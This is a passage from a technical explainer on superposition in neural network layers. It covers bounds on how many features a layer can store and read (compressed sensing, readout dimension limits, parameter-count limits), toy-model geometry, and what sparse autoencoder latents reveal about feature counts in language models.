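Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho established its main results in 2006. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum among all lists that reproduce the activation.

To see why this works, let f be the true list and f + v another list with the same activation, so that Wv = 0. Changing f to f + v lowers the sum on the k active features by at most the total of |vᵢ| over those features, and raises the sum on the inactive features by the total of |vᵢ| over them. The true list therefore has the smallest sum if, for every such v, the total of |vᵢ| over any k features is smaller than the total over the rest.

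For the three vectors at 120 degrees, v is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1). When one feature is active, two thirds of v's weight lies on the inactive features, and the method succeeds. When two are active, it can fail. For example, the true list (1, 1, 0) has absolute values that sum to 2, but (0, 0, −1) gives the same activation with a sum of 1. If feature values can't be negative, (0, 0, −1) is ruled out and the method recovers (1, 1, 0).

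Random feature vectors meet the condition for all sets of k features at once if d is at least a constant times k log(n/k). This order of magnitude makes sense because specifying which k of the n features are active takes roughly that much information. For 20 features out of a million, it takes about 338 bits. With natural logarithms, k log(n/k) is 216, so the required width is 216 times the constant.

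Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that a layer could store k active features in a multiple of k dimensions by recording each feature's value and index number, as a computer's memory does. But a small error in an index number would then point to an unrelated feature, whereas if features are stored as directions, a small error in the activation changes the readings only slightly.

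A network layer can carry out part of an iterative method for solving an optimisation problem, though it can't solve the problem in one step. Such methods start from a rough estimate of the feature values, then repeatedly compute the part of the activation that the estimate leaves unexplained, correct the estimate and set small values to zero. Each round consists of weighted sums and a threshold. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can run algorithms of this kind, so several layers together may be able to read features that one layer can't. When Vompa added 16 such rounds to an SAE for an image model, the share of variance the SAE explained rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

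### One fixed weighted sum per feature

A single layer has to make do with weighted sums. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are necessary if a fixed readout vector rᵢ for each feature must satisfy

|rᵢ·h − fᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every list of values between −1 and 1 with at most k nonzero entries. They prove that a constant times k² log n dimensions are enough, and that a constant times (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. Both constants depend on ε. The number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but twice as many active features require roughly four times as many dimensions.

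The proof that k² log n is enough uses random vectors. Choose feature vectors of length 1 whose overlaps are all below ε/k, and use each feature's own vector to read it. The interference on any feature is then a sum of at most k terms, each below ε/k in absolute value, so the error is below ε. The coin-flip construction from the previous section provides n such vectors if d is at least 4 ln n divided by the square of the permitted overlap, which gives

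d ≥ 4k² ln n/ε².

For n = 1,000,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the permitted overlap is 0.025 and the formula gives about 88,000 dimensions.

Designed vectors do much better than random ones. With s = 1,601, mutually unbiased bases provide 2.6 million vectors in 3,202 dimensions, and no overlap exceeds 0.02499. A layer of that width could therefore store the million features and read any 20 of them to within 0.5. The figure of 88,000 comes more from the largest overlaps between random vectors than from a limit on what a layer can hold.

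The number of dimensions needed can't fall much further. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extends the total-overlap bound to readout vectors that differ from the feature vectors. If every rᵢ·wᵢ equals 1, the squares of the other products rᵢ·wⱼ sum to at least n(n−d)/d. When n is much larger than d, some readout vector must therefore have an average squared product of nearly 1/d or more with the other features' vectors. If we activate the k features whose products with that readout vector are largest in magnitude, with signs that make their contributions add up, the error is at least about k/√d. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires at least about (k/ε)² dimensions, or 1,600 in the example. The number needed for readouts of this kind is between about 1,600 and 3,202.

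### Why the necessary number also grows with n

The argument just given has no term that grows with n. Garg and colleagues' lower bound has one, and it also covers readout vectors for which rᵢ·wᵢ is only close to 1. They assume that all readings are accurate and show that this leads to a contradiction if d is too small.

When feature i is active alone with value 1, its reading is rᵢ·wᵢ, which must be within ε of 1. When feature i is inactive and k others are active with value 1, the dot products of rᵢ with their feature vectors must add up to less than ε in absolute value. The proof therefore relies on finding a readout vector rᵢ whose dot products with 2k other feature vectors each exceed ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, and activating k features whose dot products share a sign pushes the reading of the inactive feature i above ε in absolute value.

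Garg and colleagues look for such a readout vector by starting from the n-by-n table of products rᵢ·wⱼ, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries near 1. Alon's theorem implies that a table of such low rank has a large entry off the diagonal, but applying it to the whole table yields only one. A single product contradicts the guarantee only if it exceeds ε, and an argument based on one product would give a bound that doesn't grow with k.

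They therefore apply it to smaller tables, each made of the rows and columns for any r = n/(4k+1) features. A smaller table still has rank at most d, so if d is too small, it contains a product larger than ε/k. Two features are an interfering pair if either one's readout vector has such a product with the other's feature vector. In the example, r is about 12,346, so any 12,346 of the million features would include at least one interfering pair.

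It follows that interfering pairs must be common. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between the two members of each interfering pair. Any r points have at least one line among them. A theorem by Pál Turán gives the smallest number of lines that makes this possible. The most economical graph splits the points into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a group. The number of lines is therefore at least

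n²/(2r) − n/2 = 2kn.

Each line represents at least one large product. With n rows in the table, some row must have at least 2k of them, and this is the contradiction. Solving for d shows that, for small ε, it must be at least a constant times

(k/ε)² log(n/k)/log(k/ε).

The proof works if ε is above √5·k^(3/2)/√n, which is 0.2 in the example. It doesn't specify the constant in the bound, so it gives no definite number of dimensions. Mutually unbiased bases show that the bound has the right order in at least one range. At the largest permitted overlap, their n is about (k/ε)⁴. For fixed ε, their dimension and the lower bound are then both proportional to k².

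### Feature vectors may point the same way

The guarantee leaves the overlaps among the feature vectors themselves open, and a numerical version of Garg and colleagues' construction with long common components shows how large they can be. Start from nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, …, cₙ of length 1, and set

wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and rᵢ = cᵢ + 3b,

where a and b are two more vectors of length 1. If a and b each have a dimension of their own, perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, then rᵢ·wⱼ is exactly cᵢ·cⱼ. The common components then don't affect the readings at all, and cost only two dimensions. Yet any two feature vectors now overlap by about 0.9, and each feature vector overlaps with its own readout vector by only 0.1.

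The vectors in this example have a length of √10, or about 3.2. Shorter feature vectors can overlap much less. If no feature or readout vector is longer than 1 and ε is 0.05, each feature vector must overlap with its own readout vector by at least 0.95. Two different feature vectors can then overlap by at most about 0.36.

Researchers have disagreed over whether an SAE's reading weights or its writing weights contain a feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has two directions, one for reading and one for writing. In real models, the products of the rows of the SAE's reading matrix E with the columns of its writing matrix D measure interference between features more directly than the overlap between columns of D does. Two columns can overlap heavily even if their features don't interfere.

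### What a bias and an activation function change

Neurons usually add a constant (the bias) to their weighted sum and then apply an activation function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that these two steps reduce the number of dimensions needed by at most a constant factor. Their proof covers the case where k is below √n and the neurons must correctly tell whether each feature is present, for every input with at most k active features.

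The proof by interfering pairs also works when features are either 0 or 1 and a readout only has to compare rᵢ·h with a threshold, because enough interference moves a sum to the wrong side of any threshold. The only change is that 1/k replaces ε/k. The same bound applies to a neuron with an increasing activation function. Such a function preserves the order of its inputs, so if the neuron's output separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, a threshold on the weighted sum does too.

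In the earlier example with vectors +1 and −1, the ReLU's large advantage was in average error. As features become rarer, inputs on which both features are active affect the average less, but a guarantee for every combination still has to include them.

### The worst combination and a typical one

The guarantees so far cover the worst possible combination of active features, in which all interference on some feature has the same sign. With random vectors, most combinations are far better. Each overlap is typically about 1/√d, and its sign is as likely to be positive as negative. The contributions partly cancel, so the sum of k of them grows like √k instead of k, and the typical error is about

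√(k/d).

At d = 4,096 and k = 20, this is 0.07. Across all million features, the largest error on such an input is about 0.35, still below 0.5. If an adversary could choose the active features, the 20 with the largest overlaps with a typical feature could together cause an error of about 1.4, which is larger than the signal itself.

The typical overlap in this example is only 0.016, while the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggests a limit of about √(8 ln n/d), or 0.16. The two are easy to confuse, and treating the limit as typical leads to the rule that at most d/(8 ln n) features can be active at once. This rule can be too strict. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, it gives a maximum of two, although all 100 could be active without interference if their vectors were perpendicular.

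Vompa proves a guarantee for the typical case. It assumes that the feature vectors are random and that the active features and their values do not depend on the vectors. For any one set of k active features, all n readings are then within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

when the activation contains no other noise. The proof uses the same tail estimate as the coin-flip construction, but applies it to the whole sum of interference instead of each overlap, and then adds the chances of failure over the n features. This replaces k² with k. For the main example and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. In 40,000 simulated inputs for each setting, with up to 24 active features, a closely related estimate predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

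The results for the main example are as follows.

| Readout | Which combinations it covers | Dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis pursuit, random vectors | every one | a constant times 216 |
| Weighted sums, random vectors | every one | about 88,000 |
| Weighted sums, mutually unbiased bases | every one | 3,202 |
| Weighted sums, random vectors | any one, with 99% probability | about 3,060 |

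The typical error alone doesn't show whether a layer is too full, because an error that is rare for any one feature can still occur many times among a million features. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, the vectors are random, and each active feature has the value 1. The normal distribution then predicts the following number of false alarms, meaning inactive features with readings above 0.5.

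| Active features (k) | Typical error | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.07 | almost never any |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

At k = 100, the typical error is still small, but false alarms outnumber the active features by almost seven to one.

Interference also limits how precisely a later layer can read a feature's value. With a typical error of 0.07, the layer can distinguish about 14 levels between 0 and 1. As k grows, it can distinguish fewer levels, until it can tell only whether the feature is on or off.

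Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering features' exact values from recovering which features are active, and the results can be very different. In the main example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million independent features, each active on 0.002% of inputs, so 20 are active on average. Each feature has an allocated capacity of about 0.004, which is also the R² of its best linear readout. By that measure the layer hardly stores the features, yet a threshold at 0.5 almost always identifies the active ones. The R² is low because a feature that is nearly always zero has a tiny variance, so even small errors are large in comparison.

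These typical figures all assume that the overlap between two features is unrelated to how often they occur together. Training can break this assumption. It may keep the overlap small between features that often occur together, which reduces interference on ordinary text, or it may give related features a positive overlap, as with "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' network. Vompa points out that positive overlap helps on familiar combinations, but a model also has to understand unusual ones such as "Christmas in July", where the usual association is misleading.

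### Computing many new features with few neurons

A later layer has to read the features accurately and then compute something from the readings. A layer with d neurons takes only d weighted sums, so it can't have a separate neuron for each of a million features. It has to compute in superposition too, with each neuron taking part in many computations.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can work for the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). Computing the AND of every pair among n features this way takes n(n−1)/2 neurons.

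Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so its output is positive only if at least two features in its subset are active. To find the AND of features 3 and 8, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons respond. If only one is active, a neuron responds only when its subset contains another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, and averaging keeps the resulting error small.

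For a fixed k and ε, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log n if the n features arrive on separate inputs. If they arrive in superposition, the layer first has to separate them approximately, and a width of about √n times logarithmic factors is enough. Logarithmic factors can matter a lot, since Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power of log₂ n, which appears in the first result, is about 25 billion for a million features. The construction therefore shows how the width grows, but it can't be used to calculate how wide an actual layer has to be.

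Hänni and colleagues require readings to be accurate to within ε, as Garg and colleagues do, because a weaker condition fails when layers build on one another. The weaker condition requires only that some threshold separate inputs with a feature from those without it, however small the gap between the two groups. Even if two features both meet this condition, there may be no ReLU layer after which a threshold can separate the inputs that have both features from the rest.

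Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that push readings near 0 or 1 closer to those values. A deep network built this way can run logical circuits that process n features at every step, with a width of about n^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most k features active throughout. At fixed k, a network of width d can thus carry about d^1.5 features through many steps of computation.

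They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair readable. A probe may therefore find such a feature in a model that never learned to compute it and doesn't use it.

### A limit from the number of parameters

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on computation that doesn't depend on geometry. The simplest task it considers is rearranging n features, so that each feature's value moves to the place of another. There are n! possible rearrangements, and a network design that can carry out any of them needs a different parameter setting for each. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly n log₂ n.

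A network with a fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has a number of parameter bits proportional to d². Hence n log n can be at most a constant times d², which gives

n ≤ a constant times d²/log d.

For a million features, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million bits. With one matrix and eight bits per weight, the network needs a width of at least 1,520. At a width of 4,096, the limit is about six million features.

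The same count applies to a network that must compute any ordered list of n ANDs of two features. The limit holds for any activation function, even when only two inputs are active at a time. It also holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, provided the fraction is below one half. The proof for that case uses tasks whose correct answers differ on so many inputs that even a faulty network's answers identify its task.

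Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. They assign each AND a random set of neurons, and the network sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU then leave a signal only if both inputs are active. The next step averages over the set to suppress interference from other ANDs and stores the result in superposition again. This works for inputs that appear in few ANDs, and the network uses other methods for the rest. It computes n ANDs exactly with about √n log n neurons, and its output can feed into another such network without errors accumulating. Adler and Shavit, with Dan Alistarh, later found the same routing pattern in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

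The construction works only when at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by about k·2^k·log n. For k = 20, k·2^k alone is about 21 million, so the construction comes close to the limit only when very few inputs are active. Some cap on the number of active inputs is probably unavoidable, because computing ANDs in superposition in a single layer without a cap would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about how long it takes to find a perpendicular pair in a large set of vectors.

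### How the limit fits with exponential storage

The greedy construction from the previous section fits at least 10³⁶ vectors with overlaps of at most 0.2 into a layer of 4,096 dimensions. If at most two features are active, the interference is at most 0.4, so later layers could read every stored feature with weighted sums. Six million computed features seem very few compared with 10³⁶ readable ones.

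The two numbers measure different things. The storage results assume that the activation is already the sum of the active features' vectors, and cover only whether a readout can recover the values. They don't count the parameters needed to detect 10³⁶ properties of the input and write each along its own direction. In Adler and Shavit's tasks, the parameters have to specify what each output is, which takes about log₂ n bits per feature. A layer can therefore store far more features than its network could learn to compute separately.

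The limit applies to a design that must perform every task in a large family, so a particular task may need far less. Hänni and colleagues' network performs one fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of features. It makes about n²/2 new features readable with a width of only about √n, well below what Adler and Shavit's formula requires for that many outputs. But its parameters don't have to select among different tasks, and the count leaves out the readout vectors that pick out each pair.

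The ceiling also rises with more layers or more bits per weight, because the parameters then contain more information. If only the set of computed ANDs matters, not their order, there are fewer tasks to tell apart, and the proven minimum falls from about n log n bits to about n when the network may make some mistakes.

The same count limits what fine-tuning can add. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 65,536 trainable numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits each. Such an adapter could rearrange at most about 71,000 features into any chosen order, however many the layer stores.

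## How close do trained networks come to these limits?

Small networks trained on artificial data can use nearly all the capacity that geometry allows, often by arranging features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Directions estimated from language models come within about 20% of the smallest possible average interference, but random directions come even closer, so we can infer little from this about what training achieves. No one has yet counted the features in a language model's layer. The evidence suggests that a layer has plenty of room for rare features but much less for common ones.

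### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress n feature values into d dimensions and read feature i as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), so each feature's vector is also its readout vector. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and left out the rest. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 10%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

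Inputs with a single active feature explain these choices. If that feature has the value 1 and the biases are zero, the loss added up over the features is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls when the network stores a feature at full length. The second grows only with positive overlaps, so opposite pairs cost nothing, but by Rankin's bound only 2d features can avoid positive overlaps. Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon overlap by 0.31. The network copes by learning a slightly negative bias, which cuts off weak readings, and by adjusting the lengths of the vectors to compensate.

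Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range, because the networks kept storing features in opposite pairs. Individual features' allocated capacities clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for four features in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for eight features in a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

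The capacities also show how the networks combine shapes. Five features in three dimensions can form two triangular pyramids joined at the base. Three of the features then have a capacity of 2/3 and two have 1/2, rather than 3/5 each, because the shape consists of a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane. Features in the triangle don't interfere with those in the pair, and the capacities add up to three, the maximum.

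Small changes in the data can make such a shape collapse. In a pentagon of features that are each active 5% of the time, making one feature rarer causes the others to shift towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement is two opposite pairs, and the fifth feature is no longer stored. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, so a trained network may stay in the worse one.

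### When a feature gets a whole dimension

Scherlis and colleagues found a condition for sharing in a simpler toy model, where the layer has to compute Σ vᵢfᵢ² and the weight vᵢ sets the importance of feature i. The feature values are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, which is the average of f⁴. The network's output is the squared length of h plus a constant. If feature i has capacity Cᵢ and its vector has the best length for that capacity, its share of the loss works out as

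2vᵢ²(κ−1)(1−Cᵢ) / (2 + (κ−3)Cᵢ).

When κ is above 3, each increase in the capacity given to a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, so it is better to spread capacity over many features. Below 3, each increase reduces the loss by more than the one before, and the best solution gives a whole dimension to each of the most important features and nothing to the rest. The threshold of 3 is the fourth moment of a standard normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability p, with values of equal size and either sign, has κ = 1/p, so spreading capacity is better if features are active less than a third of the time.

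The formula also gives the range of importance weights over which features share dimensions. Let v* be the smallest weight at which a feature gets a whole dimension. Features with weights between 2v*/(κ−1) and v* get a fraction of a dimension, and those with lower weights get none. For features active 5% of the time, κ is 20, so a feature whose weight is just over a tenth of v* still gets part of a dimension.

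The neat shapes may not persist in crowded layers. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the toy experiments with 20 dimensions and up to 160 equally important features, using three random seeds for each setting. Even with only 20 features, which can all be perpendicular, 82% seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps when each was active 1% of the time. The sharing disappeared after 8,000 steps. Rare features receive few updates, so an undertrained network can appear to use superposition.

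In the most crowded setting, with 160 features each active 1% of the time, every feature overlapped slightly with very many others. Bal's measure of capacity, 0.08 per feature, leaves out the squared length of the vectors, which was 1.40. Including it gives an allocated capacity of about 0.11. The highest possible average is 20/160 = 0.125. Random vectors of equal length would also have about 0.11, so training did no better than chance by this measure.

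### Comparison with the Welch bound

The average interference in a trained layer is easy to compare with its lower bound if we know the feature vectors. Borobia and colleagues use the best linear readout for each feature instead of its own vector. With S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, as in the proof about capacities, they define the leverage of feature i as hᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ. The best readout vector with rᵢ·wᵢ = 1 is S⁻¹wᵢ/hᵢ, and its squared products with the other feature vectors add up to 1/hᵢ − 1. The leverages add up to d, so the total interference Σ(1/hᵢ) − n is smallest when they all equal d/n. This minimum is n(n−d)/d, which is the same as the total-overlap bound.

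The ratio R of the actual total to this minimum therefore measures how unevenly leverage is spread over the features. It doesn't measure how well the layer works, since even a set of duplicated perpendicular vectors has an R of exactly 1. Random vectors have nearly equal leverages, so their R is also very close to 1.

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 24 SAE dictionaries and for 16 weight matrices of a small language model, covering five model families in all. They also trained 400 small networks to recover lists of ones and zeros from a narrower layer. For these networks, the results below cover the case with twice as many features as dimensions.

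| Set of vectors | R |
| --- | --- |
| Random vectors of the same shapes as the dictionaries | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| SAE dictionaries and weight matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Small networks trained on the fourth power of the error | 1.0001–1.0006 |
| Small networks trained on the squared error | 18.6–32.3 |

All 40 released matrices were further from the bound than random vectors of the same shape. The difference is modest. Even at the largest R, a typical error is only about 10% larger. The difference seems to come from what the models have learned. When SAEs were trained with the same recipe on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy, R was higher for the real model in all ten layers, though this is the only such pair. The layer affects R more than the dictionary size does. In Qwen3-8B, R was 1.20 at layer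 17 and 1.02 at the last layer, while dictionaries of very different sizes for a single Pythia-160m layer all had an R of about 1.07.

In the small networks, the choice of loss made the biggest difference. Training on the squared error left some feature vectors much shorter than others, and the shortest were almost impossible to read. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, produced nearly equal leverages.

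A harder test is how many features can be active before some combination makes one of them unreadable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion for the readout ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), when features are either 0 or 1 and the readout only has to show which are active. It works for every combination of up to k features if and only if, for each feature i, the k largest positive overlaps plus the k−1 largest negative ones, in absolute value, add up to less than |wᵢ|². (For vectors of other lengths, dot products replace the overlaps.) For an equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1, this allows

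k = ⌊m/2⌋, where m is √(d(n−1)/(n−d)) rounded up,

or about half of √d when n is much larger than d. Typical combinations can be much larger. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the formula guarantees three active features, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example where the readout correctly finds six.

The small networks of Borobia and colleagues fall somewhat short of this standard. With 800 features in 400 dimensions, the networks trained on the fourth power of the error allowed any ten features to be active at once, compared with eight for random vectors. An equiangular tight frame of that size, if one existed, would allow at least 14. The advantage over random vectors also shrank as the networks grew, from a factor of 1.42 at 50 dimensions to 1.18 at 400.

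The SAE dictionaries and weight matrices did worse than random vectors on a related test. Once 13 to 45 features were active, some combination was certain to make a feature unreadable by any weighted sum and threshold. That is 4 to 40 fewer active features than for random vectors of the same shape. The Pythia dictionaries, for example, keep 64 latents active at a time. If the latents are anything like the model's features, language models operate far beyond the point where every combination is readable, and must rely on the unreadable combinations being rare.

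### Estimates from token vectors and from the loss

A language model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary at the input, can be read directly from its weights. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the overlaps between these vectors in dozens of open models and took the mean overlap plus two standard deviations as each model's tolerance ε. The models fell into two classes, one with ε below 0.1 and the other with ε above 0.2. In the second class, the average overlap was often far above zero, and most of the models use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them. These models may still store features in superposition, because a component common to all vectors need not prevent features from being read accurately, as Garg and colleagues' construction shows.

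Guha then estimated how many directions fit at the measured tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and an ε of 0.0645, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gives 8 directions. With a constant fitted to random vectors, it gives 277. The model has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concluded that training packs vectors far better than chance. To estimate how much better, Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors apart, in up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fitted

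n ≤ d·exp(dε²/1.293),

where the number of directions depends on the ratio n/d. The formula's average error was 8%, against 975% for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula. A version with four fitted constants gives 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

However, the comparison with random vectors is misleading, because 277 is the number of random vectors for which no pair exceeds ε, whereas Guha defines the model's ε as a level that some pairs always exceed. By Guha's definition, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have an ε of 0.031, however many there were. The embeddings of Llama 2 7B overlap about twice as much. Guha also found that wider models tend to have a smaller ε, and suggests that they may favour reliable readings over capacity, but random vectors would show the same trend because their overlaps shrink as 1/√d.

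The figure of 40 million is also very uncertain. The one-constant formula gives 2.2 billion for the same model, and both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the experiment. Neither is a true upper limit. Mutually unbiased bases with s = 2,048 place 4.2 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.0221. The one-constant formula allows only about 19,000 at that overlap. Guha stresses that the estimates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute numbers, and that they describe possible directions, not learned features. The idea that features inside the model have the same tolerance as its token embeddings is also only a hypothesis.

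Another approach is to look for signs of crowding in how the loss falls as models get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks on features that, like words, occur with different frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition with a term in the training rule that either shrank the feature vectors or pulled their lengths towards 1.

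When there was little superposition, the networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1), where d is the layer's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by 13%. When the networks stored all features, the loss came from interference between them. For a wide range of frequency distributions, it fell roughly as 1/d, because the average squared overlap of many well-spread vectors is about 1/d. Doubling the width therefore about halved the loss.

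Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses fall with width at about the predicted rate. This is good evidence that the models store more features than they have dimensions, but not that they arrange them especially well, since random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Wider models usually have more layers and parameters too, so it's hard to attribute the lower loss to width alone.

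### Why related features cluster

An even spread is the best arrangement only if features are unrelated. Suppose two features always have the same value f and share one dimension. If both vectors are 0.71, each reading is 0.5f + 0.5f = f, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the overlap, and the squared lengths add up to 1, compared with 2 if the features were stored separately.

Prieto and colleagues extend this argument to many features. If the values of n features vary in only d independent directions, a linear layer of d dimensions can reconstruct them all by projecting onto those directions, the principal components of the data. The interference on each feature is then proportional to the feature's own value. The squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to d with this projection, whereas they add up to about n if the network stores every feature at full length and filters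 out the interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

In real data, the features vary in more than d ways, so networks mix the two strategies. Prieto and colleagues' word-compressing network had to store 10,000 common words. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. In a smaller experiment, 12 features correlated like the months of the year formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs in six to ten, and perpendicular directions in 12.

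The network could reconstruct some words well only when related words appeared with them. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but did much better in real passages, where the band members' surnames often occur nearby. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When they occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive.

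Because this network's features are known, it is also possible to count how many it stores. Suppose a word counts as recovered if its R² is at least 0.5, which is a lenient standard. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. The total is 4,595 words, or 5.7 per dimension. This network only reconstructs word lists and is much simpler than a language model, so the ratio may not hold for language models.

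In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, whether correlated features clustered depended on how much room there was. The features took perpendicular directions when there was enough room, lay side by side when there was less, and merged into one feature, their sum, when there was even less. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that the structure of real text makes clustering more useful. Clustering could also explain why the SAE dictionaries were further from the Welch bound than random vectors, though no one has tested the connection directly.

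A circle or cluster can also arise without crowding. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so pair frequencies gave no basis for grouping them, yet the cities' positions in the layer formed a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98. The network stored the coordinates as two continuous features because the task required them.

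### What SAE latents count

Most estimates of the number of features in a language model come from SAEs, whose size the researcher chooses. Larger SAEs often split a general latent into several specific ones, and two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn different latents. A model whose SAE has a million latents may therefore have far fewer than a million features, or far more.

Good scores are not conclusive, because an SAE can do well on some tests with directions that it has hardly learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions stay at or near their random starting values. For one common type of SAE, the best restricted version was only 1.9% worse at identifying a concept from a single latent and 2.7% worse at changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way. It explained 13.1% less of the variance, so training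 the directions does improve reconstruction.

Matching latents to known features can mislead too. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, and counted a feature as found if the absolute overlap between its direction and some latent's was at least 0.9. In one good SAE, all 22 features met this standard, but two of the matching latents never became active when their feature was present. This happened because some pairs of features point in opposite directions. A single latent can then match both features in absolute value but respond to only one of them, so an SAE can merge features as well as split them.

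Other evidence suggests that many latents are stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large models that turn texts into vectors. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across SAEs trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. General latents that split into specific ones as the SAEs grew sometimes reappeared alongside them at the largest sizes.

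Peng and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If each activation is a sum of a few features, then under certain conditions an SAE that is too small recovers the most common features, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. The theory makes it more plausible that SAEs find real features, but it doesn't give the total number of features. On this account, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would at best give a lower limit on that number. Counting every latent would make even this limit too high, because 30% of them have no consistent matches.

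### How much room is left

The number of available directions is unlikely to limit a real layer. In 4,096 dimensions, 4.2 million directions fit with overlaps of at most 0.0221, far more than the number of features in any dictionary discussed here. Interference is a tighter limit because it grows with the number of active features.

The SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B allow a rough estimate. The model has 2,048 dimensions, and one of the SAEs has about 65,000 latents. If the latents were real features with random directions, and 80 were active with a value of 1, the typical error would be √(80/2048), or about 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then produce about 370 false alarms, more than four for every active feature. With 160 active, there would be about 2,400. The model works, so some of these assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps fewer features are active than the SAE suggests,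 some are much stronger than others, or the overlaps between features that occur together are unusually small or helpful.

The same calculation shows what a new feature would cost. For random directions, the average squared interference on any reading is about

(1/d) Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ²,

where pⱼ is how often feature j is active and aⱼ is its strength when it is. Ten thousand new features of strength 1, each active on one token in a million, add only 0.01 to a sum of about 80. A single feature active on a tenth of all tokens adds ten times as much.

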